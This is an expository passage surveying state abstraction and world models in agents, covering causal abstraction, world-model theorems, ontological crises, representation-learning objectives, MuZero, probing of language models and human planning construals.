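Suppose half a mole of each kind of argon fills its own half of a container at 300 K. An experimenter without whifnium describes the contents as one mole of argon at a given temperature and volume, and expects no work from mixing the two halves. An experimenter with a whifnium piston can get about 860 joules of work from the mixing. A second piston that held back only the other kind would yield about 860 joules more.

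In Jaynes's view, the first experimenter has made no mistake, because their description correctly predicts the result of everything they can do. On this account, entropy depends on both the gas and the variables the experimenter has chosen to control. But the description is reliable only while nobody else can control more variables. A rival with whifnium could produce results that the first experimenter would mistake for violations of the second law.

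### Setting a summary to a value

An agent may also want to act on the summary directly, but "set f(X) to this value" may not describe a single action. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, 2004) illustrates this problem with total cholesterol, which is mainly the sum of LDL and HDL. In the paper's example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it.

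Suppose each 10 points of LDL adds 1 percentage point to a patient's risk of heart disease, and each 10 points of HDL subtracts 2. A patient has 150 points of LDL and 50 of HDL, and a doctor wants to reduce the total from 200 to 180. Lowering LDL by 20 would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, but lowering HDL by 20 would increase it by 4. Total cholesterol may still predict heart disease well in untreated people, because their LDL and HDL occur in the usual proportions.

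HDL may have the same problem. Several drugs that raised HDL failed to prevent heart attacks in later trials, and one possible reason is that "HDL" groups together particles with different effects.

Researchers on causal abstraction have worked out when a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one. Paul Rubenstein, Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues proposed a condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They start with a list of allowed interventions on the detailed model and a map ω that pairs each with an intervention on the coarse model. Write P(x | do(i)) for the probability of the detailed state x after intervention i, and P′ for the coarse model's probabilities. For every allowed intervention i and every summary z,

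P(f(X) = z | do(i)) = P′(z | do(ω(i))).

Intervening on the details and then summarizing gives the same probabilities as making the matching intervention in the coarse model. ω must also preserve order, so that if one intervention sets everything another does and more, the same holds for their coarse versions.

Total cholesterol fails this condition if the doctor can change both LDL and HDL. The doctor could set the total to 180 by lowering either one, but the two choices lead to different risks, and the coarse model can give only one. Tracking LDL and HDL separately would fix this. The total also meets the condition if every available drug lowers LDL and leaves HDL alone, because "lower the total by 20" then has a single effect on risk. It would fail again if a drug that lowers HDL became available.

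Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern objected in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019) that the condition is too easy to meet. It lets the modeller choose ω freely, so ω may pair unrelated interventions, and the probabilities may match only because of how likely certain background conditions happen to be. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from f. An intervention counts as setting the summary to z only if the detailed states it allows correspond exactly to the coarse states in which the summary is z. They also require the coarse model's equations to hold whatever the probabilities of the background conditions, although the coarse model's own probabilities may need adjusting. The strong version of their condition requires every intervention on the coarse model to have a detailed counterpart.

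The robot's location shows why the choice of intervention matters. "Put the robot at Home" is clear enough because all Home states are worth 10, but "Put the robot Away" could leave it with a value of 8.90 or 8.01, depending on its battery.

*Causally Abstracted Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), by Fabio Massimo Zennaro and colleagues, applies causal abstraction to choosing actions. It studies how agents that repeatedly choose among actions with unknown payoffs can use what they learned in one causal model when they act in a coarser or finer one. Agreement between the models does not guarantee a good choice. For example, suppose treatment A cures a patient in 1 day with probability 0.9 and in 10 days otherwise, while treatment B always takes 6 days. A coarse model that records only whether the patient recovers within a week can predict the exact probability of this for each treatment. B looks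 better in that model, at 100% against 90%. But a patient who wants the shortest illness on average should choose A, which takes 1.9 days on average, and the coarse model omits the exact length of the illness.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Each additional goal can require details that earlier goals did not. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model needs only the properties relevant to its purpose. For an agent that has to handle almost any goal, nearly every property may be relevant.

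*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't become competent at a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out the environment's transition probabilities.

The analysis assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state s at some point, then be in state t on the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is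 at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

The original robot breaks one of these assumptions, because it never leaves Home and can't change colour. Suppose it gets extra buttons that let it go out, drain its battery and repaint itself. To find out how likely Go is to bring a charged robot Home, a tester can offer it an either-or goal:

- start by pressing the first button, then press Go 100 times while Away with a full battery, and get Home at most k times
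- start by pressing the second button, then do the same, but get Home more than k times.

The robot's first press shows which result it treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.9, a perfect robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 onwards. The tester concludes that the probability is about 0.9 without opening up the robot or ever watching Go succeed or fail.

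For a transition with true probability P, the theorem says that the tester's estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each of the 100 presses adds two sub-goals and the opening press adds one, so n = 201. With P = 0.9, the bound is 0.030 for a perfect agent, 0.042 for one with a failure rate of 0.5, and 0.095 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have good information if it can handle long goals. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

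The result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for such goals. A robot that has one press to get Home should press Go whether the chance that Go works is 0.9 or 0.1, so its choice doesn't reveal which chance is correct.

The experiments tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recorded random behaviour and failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

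### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but as Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It is still more informative than the Good Regulator theorem, which even a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy.

The goals in the proof are also unusual. They are almost bets on how often something will happen, so unsurprisingly an agent has to know the odds to choose well. The proof needs only about n such goals, not every goal up to depth n, but few people would give a household robot a goal such as getting home at most 89 times out of 100.

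*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) replaces these goals with simpler ones, in which the agent chooses between aiming for a run of successes and aiming for a run of failures. Suppose a perfect robot would rather aim for 21 successes in a row with Go than for one failure, but would rather aim for one failure than for 22 successes. If p is the chance that Go works, then p²¹ is at least 1 − p and p²² is at most 1 − p, so p is between about 0.897 and 0.901. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

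Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for its first press and reveal nothing. The extended theorem even covers agents that can't see the state. An agent that receives the same observation everywhere can't tell where it is, but it can still achieve these goals because they require only one informed choice, at the start. After that it can press buttons at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually pass through the right state often enough. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

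The theorem also depends on which states the goals involve. Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if the goals concern only what it observes. The same applies to a summary. The robot has to know how its colour changes if some goals are about being red, but not if every goal concerns its location.

### Carrying a summary over to new tasks

Designers often want a summary that lets an agent reuse what it learned on one task in another, which is less demanding than competence at every goal. Summaries built for one goal can be poor at this. For example, in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (Han and Tschiatschek, 2021), an agent moves between rooms that contain objects. A summary that nearly preserved the optimal Q-values for finding a key was no use for finding a star.

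Their alternative describes each skill by how much of each feature, such as keys picked up or doors opened, it is expected to collect, with later features discounted. States can share a block if the skills available there collect similar features and lead to similar places. The bound on the lost value covers any task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features, though larger weights make the bound looser. It does not cover tasks that reward something outside the list of features.

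*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) uses a similar idea. The manuscript records work finished in 2021. It uses the term "outcomes" for the features that can affect reward. In its example, two mazes contain green and red tiles. Stepping on green gives a reward of 10 in both mazes, while stepping on red gives −10 in one and −1 in the other. The outcomes are "stepped on green" and "stepped on red", and each maze has its own weights for them. An outcome-predictive state representation describes a state by the outcomes the agent predicts from there, so two places in different mazes can have the same description if the same actions lead to the same coloured tiles.

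Such a summary should allow a good policy in the new task, which they call transfer value. It should also map as many of the new task's states as possible to descriptions the agent met in the old task, which they call transfer cover. They argue that, except in trivial cases, no summary can maximize both.

Suppose the agent describes each place by the tiles it could reach in ten steps. If a new place matches an old one, the agent knows a lot about what to do there, but few places in a new maze will match. If the description covers only one step, nearly every place will match, but most places will be described as "no coloured tile nearby", and a single rule for all of them won't get the agent to a distant green tile.

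Vereecken and colleagues prove that transfer can be optimal where the descriptions match, but only for what they call plannable problems, in which a fixed sequence of actions does as well as any policy that reacts to events. This excludes cases like the coin call, where predictions for each fixed sequence did not capture the advantage of looking at the coin before calling. To cover more of a new task, Vereecken and colleagues divide behaviour into short skills, each with its own simpler summary. They report that skills learned from demonstrations made learning much faster in tasks the agent had never seen.

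### When the model of the world changes

An agent that changes its idea of what the low-level states are has to redefine its summary. In 1863, the mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covered two different minerals, now known as jadeite and nephrite. A collector who wanted to own as much jade as possible then had to decide whether both counted. The chemistry didn't determine the answer, and most people went on calling both minerals jade.

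This is a small case of what AI alignment researchers call an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal refers to things that its new model doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc, who described the problem in 2011, suggested translating between the models so that their predictions agree as closely as possible. This helps where the models overlap. Suppose the robot's old model has a state called Home, and its new model describes every object by its position, including the charging dock. As long as the dock stays put, "at the dock" and "at the dock's old position" translate Home equally well. If someone moves the dock, the robot has to choose between them, and its old predictions don't favor either.

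Defining the agent's utility on the most basic physical description of the world might avoid repeated crises. Abram Demski calls this view reductive utility and argues against it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and the agent has a computable function that assigns a utility to each one. If the agent cares about beauty and the world is made of quarks, its utility function has to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

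Demski prefers a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns utilities directly to events, such as "Ann is at home". An event need not be a set of complete worlds, and there may be no complete worlds at all. The utilities only have to be consistent when the agent divides an event more finely. For any events E and A that could happen together or apart,

U(E) = P(A | E) · U(E and A) + P(not A | E) · U(E and not A).

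Suppose that when Ann is at home, she is asleep with probability ¼ and awake with probability ¾, and that her being asleep is worth 4 to the agent and her being awake is worth 8. "Ann is at home" must then be worth ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 8 = 7. This is the same averaging as in Savage's small worlds, but the agent never needs a finest description to begin the calculation.

Demski also objects to requiring utility to be computable. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads a complete history one day at a time can never confirm that the button stays unpressed forever, so even this simple preference is not computable as a function of worlds. An agent that works with events needs only the probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it never will, ¼ that it will do so on day 1,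 ⅛ on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two, so it can tell that waiting is lowering its expected utility and press the button.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed that utility should not depend on microscopic physics but thought the agent could keep an ordinary utility function. In her view, the function should apply to a description of the world in terms of the things the agent cares about, such as people or diamonds. The agent uses microscopic physics when it learns how those things behave, and its model of their behaviour can include states at any level of detail. The robot already works this way, since a discovery about batteries can change its plans without changing the meaning of Home.

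Demski replied that people do not have one fixed set of terms. He contrasted classical economics, in which only individuals and their satisfaction have value, with a hippie outlook in which people and places have good or bad energy. Someone drawn to both would have to do philosophical work to combine them, and that work might never end. Kosoy answered that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. She saw no reason why a theory of ideal agents should explain these changes, and said an AI system could simply learn about them.

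In a later review, Kosoy called the problem of choosing terms real but said that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory only hints at a solution. It doesn't specify what language the agent uses to describe events or how the agent revises the utilities of those events as it learns. She also doubted that the theory makes uncomputable preferences manageable. Suppose someone picks a random computer program, and the button gets pressed when the program halts, if it ever does. Anyone can simulate the program day by day, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed.

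Kosoy's proposal works better when an agent discovers how the things it values behave than when it discovers what they are. The jade collector can keep the same utility function after learning that jade scratches easily, but has to revise f after learning that jade is two minerals. In either case the agent has to run the tests again, because new dynamics can make different details instrumentally relevant.

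### Whether a state space is part of what people value

All of this treats the division of the world into states as a tool that is good if it serves the values the agent already has. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that this is wrong for human beings, because their valuing consists partly in how they divide up possibilities.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still treats the day as ending at sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, since part of her still values the old rules.

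For some agents, the usual picture is correct. A designer who builds a robot to walk through hedge mazes can fix the reward first, then choose the division c with the highest value of

U(π_c) − C(c),

where π_c is the best policy the robot can plan using c, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only has to find the exit can use a floor plan. In each case the division follows from the reward, so it adds nothing to what the robot values.

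Aronowitz argues that human divisions don't follow from current values in this way. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Other divisions, like Masha's, come from personal history. Keeping them all in line with changing values would take a lot of computation, so a person with limited capacity can reasonably leave old divisions in place.

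This affects what people should do when their divisions and values don't match. Hamza cares about birds and is choosing windows. He compares single and double glazing, although he knows that the coating on the glass matters much more to birds. By the tests in the earlier sections, he is using the wrong summary and should replace it. Aronowitz thinks he could also remove the mismatch by caring less about birds. In the reverse case, Zaid picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about them, though she is unsure that readers will share the intuition.

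Her argument does not apply to ideal agents. In Jeffrey's theory, dividing an event more finely never changes its value, so the choice of division can't affect what the agent prefers. The evidence about people also supports a weaker conclusion than hers. It shows that divisions have causes other than a person's present values, but not every such cause is a value. When French speakers start a new event at every turn, that doesn't mean they care about turns. Her case is stronger for people like Masha. Masha's division comes from something she once cared about, and the division still affects what she eats.

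## Learning a summary and checking what a trained agent kept

Refinement needed a full list of states and transitions to find the robot's three blocks. An agent that sees the world through a camera has no such list, so it has to learn a summary from experience. It usually does this with an encoder, a neural network that turns an observation x, such as an image, into a much shorter list of numbers, the summary z = f(x). Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a loss, a score for how far the network is from some target. The choice of target largely determines which details the summary keeps.

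Suppose each camera image shows the robot's location and colour, a small battery light, and a curtain that has nothing to do with the task. Four common targets treat these details differently.

| Training target | What the summary keeps | What it can wrongly drop |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the observation | Whatever changes many pixels | Small but important details, such as the battery light |
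| Predict the reward and the next summary | Whatever affects the rewards in the data, now or later | Almost everything, if those rewards hardly vary |
| Match bisimulation distances | Differences in rewards and next states under the current policy | Details that matter only for actions the policy doesn't take |
| Match values | Whatever affects the returns of the policies in the data | Details that matter only for other policies |

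### Reconstructing and predicting

In training by reconstruction, a second network redraws the image from the summary, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors over all the pixels. Suppose the light covers 4 pixels and the curtain 1,000, and each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the summary omits the light, the best guess for each of its pixels is 0.5, which adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the loss. Omitting the curtain adds 250, so an encoder with room for only one of them will keep the curtain.

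*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) argues that standard test problems hide this weakness because, in most simulated games, nearly everything that changes on the screen matters to the player. A self-driving car's camera, by contrast, mostly records details that don't matter for driving, such as the shapes of clouds and buildings. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) acknowledges that reconstruction has the advantage of not depending on the task, so an agent can reuse the summary when its goal changes.

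With the second target, the summary is used to predict the reward and the next summary instead of the image. This is a learned version of the test for a sequence of decisions, so the summary must keep the robot's location and battery. It can omit the curtain, but the encoder doesn't have to remove it or the colour, since a detail that rarely changes is easy to predict.

An encoder can satisfy half of this target by giving every state the same summary, because the next summary is then trivial to predict. Only the rewards prevent this. If the robot learns from a day of random button presses and never gets home, every reward is 0, so a summary with no information has a loss of 0.

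Predicting the next observation avoids this collapse. In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) train a network to make this prediction from the agent's history, then group histories that lead to the same predictions. They describe these groups as equivalent to the coarsest bisimulation, and illustrate bisimulation with a dishwashing robot that can ignore the kitchen wallpaper. But if the wallpaper stays in view, a network that predicts every observation has to retain information about it, so the groups can be finer than those a reward-based bisimulation would give.

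### Matching distances and matching values

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues train the encoder so that distances between summaries equal bisimulation distances between states. Their method, deep bisimulation for control, takes pairs of states i and j from the agent's experience and minimises

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W )².

The first term is the distance between the two summaries. The second term is the difference in reward, and W is the Wasserstein distance between a learned model's predictions of the next summaries. If two states have the same rewards and the same predicted futures, the loss pulls their summaries together. Unlike the second target, this one therefore actively removes the robot's colour from the summary.

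The original metric takes the largest difference over all actions, which is hard to compute from images. The learned version uses only the actions the agent took. If the robot has only pressed Charge, it earns 0 from every Away state and has a full battery on the next step, so the distance between the charged and empty Away states is zero and the summary leaves out the battery level. Once the robot starts trying Go, the two states lead to different futures and the loss pushes their summaries apart. The method therefore relies on the agent exploring enough. It also fails in the same way as the second target when all rewards are equal.

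Under the fourth target, the summary only has to give correct values. MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, uses this target. It encodes the current position as a summary, and a learned model predicts the next summary and the reward after each possible move. From each summary, other parts of the network predict the position's value and the promising moves. Training runs the model several steps ahead and compares its predictions with the rewards, the values and the search's preferred moves from real play. It does not compare the predicted summary with the encoding of the next real position.

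The principle behind this is value equivalence. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies if it correctly predicts the results of a planner's value calculations for them. In the version closest to MuZero, the model has to give each policy its true value. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a model guarantees optimal planning if the set contains every deterministic policy.

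A smaller set may not be enough. For example, if a robot always charges once before setting off, the value of its policy is 8.01 whether its battery starts charged or empty, so a model can match that value at the start without representing the battery. But a planner using this model could never find that a robot with a full battery should skip charging, which raises the value to 8.90.

### Sensible objectives that give bad summaries

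Many researchers train encoders to maximise some form of mutual information. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studies three versions. Z denotes the current summary, Z′ a later one and A the action.

- Forward information, I(Z′; Z, A), measures how well the summary and the action together predict the next summary.
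- State-only information, I(Z′; Z), leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, I(A; Z′ | Z), measures how well two summaries reveal the action taken between them.

An objective is sufficient if every summary that maximises it preserves the optimal Q-values. Of the three objectives compared, only forward information is sufficient. The other two can produce summaries that don't preserve these values, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

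Their counterexample for state-only information has the same structure as a building with two corridors, red and blue, and two rooms, one with a prize and one empty. Each corridor has a left and a right door, one to each room. The prize is behind the left door in the red corridor and the right door in the blue corridor. Each room has two doors, one back to each corridor. The training data come from a visitor who picks doors at random.

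A summary that distinguishes all four places has 2 bits of entropy. The current place leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next, so the state-only objective is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Merging the two corridors lowers the entropy to 1.5 bits, but it also lowers the average uncertainty about the next summary to 0.5 bits, because every room now leads to "a corridor". The objective is still 1 bit, so training on it does not favor keeping the corridors separate. A visitor who can't tell them apart finds the prize only half the time. In Rakelly and colleagues' version, planning on the merged summary likewise earned 0.5 instead of 1.0. Merging the corridors lowers forward information from 2 bits to 1, so that objective does favor keeping them separate.

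A summary trained to maximise inverse information keeps what the agent controls, but it can drop things the agent doesn't control that affect the reward. Imagine a quiz in which the screen shows one of two questions, and the correct button is left for one and right for the other. After each press, the chosen button lights up and the screen shows whether the answer was right. The lit button reveals the action perfectly, so the summary can drop the question and still maximise the objective, leaving the agent to guess. Training the summary to predict the current reward as well doesn't help, because the reward is 0 for both questions until the agent answers.

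Forward information is sufficient for every reward function that depends on the state, but the summary has to keep everything that can be predicted, whether or not it is relevant. Rakelly and colleagues suspect that no smaller summary would work for every goal, but they do not prove it.

### Experiments with distracting backgrounds

To test whether these failures occur in practice, Rakelly and colleagues used a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent that saw only the summary. The agent with the inverse-information summary learned more slowly and reached a lower score. When the researchers tried to recover the fruit's position from this summary, the error was high, as expected, because the paddle doesn't control the fruit.

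In a second version, the paddle became a gripper that had to be open to catch anything. One action fully determines whether the gripper is open at the next step, so its present state doesn't help predict its future state unless the action is known. The state-only summary dropped the gripper's state, and attempts to decode it did about as well as chance. With that summary, the best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward-information summary worked in both games and did at least as well as learning from the reward alone.

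They then replaced the plain background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at every step. Agents that learned directly from the images now did poorly in both games, and the gap between sufficient and insufficient objectives grew. The gap may have grown because an objective that doesn't require the summary to include the fruit or the gripper leaves room for the circles.

Random circles are a mild test of forward information because they are unpredictable, so an encoder loses nothing by ignoring them. Video is a harder test because each frame resembles the one before. Zhang and colleagues put natural videos behind simulated robots, and also trained a driving agent on a simulated highway with changing clouds, weather and time of day. They report that their method was substantially more robust to these distractions than methods based on reconstruction, or on prediction that captures every predictable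 feature. But their encoder also learned from the agent's value estimates, so the bisimulation distances may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### How well MuZero's model judges unfamiliar policies

If MuZero's model is accurate only for policies like the ones that produced its training data, it will be little help in finding better ones. To test this, He and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with the rewards the real environment gave for the same actions.

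The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect a step or two ahead, but the errors grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

Next they checked every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length. For the pole, with two actions and eight steps, that means 256 sequences from each starting state. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. The same thing happened over the course of training. Models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the pole and landing problems. (The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to earn different rewards.)

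The last experiment tested planning. MuZero normally searches through possible moves with help from a policy network, which suggests moves like those it has favored before. In this test, He and colleagues gave every move equal weight instead. They also removed the learned value estimates so that success would depend on the model. This search worked to some extent for the pole and failed completely in the other two problems. When the search used the policy network's suggestions, it improved on the policy network in the pole and landing problems, but far less than it did with a perfect model. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy network.

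He and colleagues conclude that the policy network saves time and also keeps the search among moves that the model predicts well. In the pole problem, they confirmed that searches using the network's suggestions explored sequences with smaller prediction errors.

The encoder may have kept every relevant detail while the model that predicts the next summary made mistakes, so these results don't show that the summary itself had lost anything. The complete agents, with value estimates and suggestions, did much better with search than without it throughout training, so the results also don't mean that MuZero plans badly in ordinary use.

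### What language models keep

Researchers have asked whether a language model builds an internal description of the world as it reads about a situation and produces text. The standard method is probing, in which a researcher records the model's internal activations and trains a small separate network, the probe, to predict some fact from them.

In a well-known case, researchers recovered the board position from a network trained to continue games of Othello. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, point out that this result is ambiguous, because one can work out most of an Othello board from the list of legal moves. The network may have kept only the information it needed to predict a legal move, which covers nearly the whole board.

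They therefore designed a task in which the possible summaries differ. A character stands beside a row of containers and can move left or right, pick up an object or put one down. The prompt describes where the objects are and where they should end up. To predict the effects of every action, a model has to track the contents of every container. To compute the optimal Q-values, it needs only the character's location, what is within reach or in hand, the next object to handle and the stops that remain. To choose the next action, it needs only the next object and its direction. None of these requires the containers' names.

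A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved about 3% of the simpler puzzles after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and 88% after further training on such puzzles. Li and colleagues scored their probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect recovery. The extra training raised the scores for the character's location, the direction of the next object and the remaining stops by roughly 40 to 70 points, but changed those for container names and full contents by less than 5 points. When the researchers altered the task so that a previously irrelevant detail mattered, the trained models encoded that detail too.

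This is good evidence for a goal-specific summary at the point where the model chooses its next action, though it doesn't show that the network had lost the rest. When the probe instead used the activations where an object was mentioned, it recovered that object's location with a score of about 96. A language model can look back at earlier words, so it doesn't have to carry everything forward to the last one.

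Later tests rely more on behaviour. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) evaluate how well models follow a chess game by looking at which legal moves are available, without needing access to activations. This is a stricter standard than playing well, because two positions can have the same best move but different legal moves. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 80–86% accuracy on small mazes when it reasoned step by step and the prompt listed which cells were connected. The model could therefore find the information it needed, but it may have reread the prompt instead of keeping a map.

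A goal-specific summary is more likely to fail when the task changes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) warns that a model with an incoherent representation of its domain can do well at one task and fail badly at a slightly different one.

### What people keep when they plan

People simplify too. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, proposed that people choose which parts of a problem to think about by weighing usefulness against effort. They call a simplified version of a problem a construal. The value of a construal c is

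VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified problem, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of elements in the construal. Someone who forgets about the couch may plan a perfect way to move the coffee table, then trip over the couch.

In the experiments, people moved a dot through mazes with seven obstacles each. The model subtracts one point for each step and one for each obstacle attended to, so an obstacle is worth including if it saves more than one step. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of all 128 combinations of obstacles and used the results to predict which obstacles people would notice.

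In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the model included. In another experiment, people said which of two obstacles had been in the maze and how confident they were. Some important obstacles blocked a tempting alternative far from the best route, so distance from the route could not explain the results. In a third, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, which revealed what they looked at while planning. The model predicted all of these measures.

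Control groups either looked at the same patterns without planning or followed someone else's marked route. These groups' answers didn't fully account for the planners' memories. Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other explanations, such as ordinary search and distance from the goal. For each of nine measures, removing their model from the combined analysis reduced the fit the most or second most.

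The theory has a problem similar to that of the looser standards for a summary. Finding the best construal requires comparing plans in the full problem, which is more work than planning with every obstacle in the first place. Ho and colleagues were explicit that they were describing what people achieve, not how. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests a method that takes less work, in which people start with almost no obstacles in mind, imagine moving towards the goal, look slightly ahead, and add an obstacle only when the imagined route is about to hit it. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while fade from memory.

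Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine experiments. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's responses in the three they highlight.

| What people did | Just-in-time model | Ho and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered where obstacles were | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Revealed hidden obstacles, first version | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Revealed hidden obstacles, second version | 0.95 | 0.74 |

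The two models fit people's memory almost equally well, but the newer one clearly fits better with what people look at while planning. If the newer model is right, people's summaries are enough to carry out the plan they are considering, but may leave out the obstacle they would need to know about to judge whether another route is better. The method also depends on the scene staying visible and on obstacles affecting only what is near them, both of which were true in these tasks.

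Attention adds details that neither the goal nor the plan requires. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the original datasets and ran a new in-person experiment. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, even after the analysis controlled for each obstacle's relevance. In the first dataset, the coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for the two nearest obstacles and −0.13 for each of the two farthest. People came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze. The strength of the effect varied considerably between people.

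*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds such biases into the model to estimate them from people's behaviour, including in a driving simulator.

### Changing one dropped detail

A designer can check a trained agent's summary directly, without knowing how the agent learned it:

1. Pick a state x that the agent might meet, and record its summary f(x).
2. Change one detail to get a new state x′, and confirm that f(x′) = f(x). If the summary changes, the agent has not dropped that detail.
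3. Find the best action and its value in each state, using the real environment, a good simulator or a planner that sees the full state.
4. Compare the results.

The third step must not use the agent's own value estimates. If those depend only on the summary, they will be the same for x and x′ however important the detail is, so the summary will always pass.

The table applies the check to the robot, assuming its summary records only location, and to the courier whose summary merges the two markets.

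| State | Detail changed | Best action and value before | Best action and value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, charged | Colour | Go, 8.90 | Go, 8.90 |
| Away, charged | Battery becomes empty | Go, 8.90 | Charge, 8.01 |
| Home, charged | Battery becomes empty | Either, 10 | Either, 10 |
| Northern market | Market becomes southern | Sell, 3 | Sell, 1 |

If no action is best in both states, the summary fails the best-action test. The check also measures the damage, which is at least 0.80 for a robot that presses Go with an empty battery.

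If the best action stays the same but its value changes, as at the markets, the agent can act on the summary but can't safely plan with it.

A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only one detail in one state, for one goal and one set of actions. The battery, for example, passes at Home but fails Away. Two details that duplicate each other can also pass separately but fail together. For a Q-learning agent, the test should compare the values of all actions, not only the best one, because a summary that merges states where the other actions' values differ may keep the agent's estimates from settling.

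Repeating the check on random states helps but can easily miss rare failures. If a detail matters in 1% of states, 100 random checks will miss it 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. It makes sense to test unusual states deliberately, as long as they can occur.

If a probe can read the robot's colour from the summary, then the summary contains the colour, but the part of the network that chooses buttons may ignore it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that language models can form internal representations from a prompt and still be unable to use them for later predictions. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since it may be stored elsewhere, as the object locations were in Li and colleagues' experiment.

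To find out whether an agent uses a detail, a researcher has to change the detail inside the summary and watch what the agent does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such an experiment on models that read stories about beakers. The researchers replaced the activations for one beaker with those from a different story. The models' output often, but not always, matched the edited situation, which is tentative evidence that they were using the representation.

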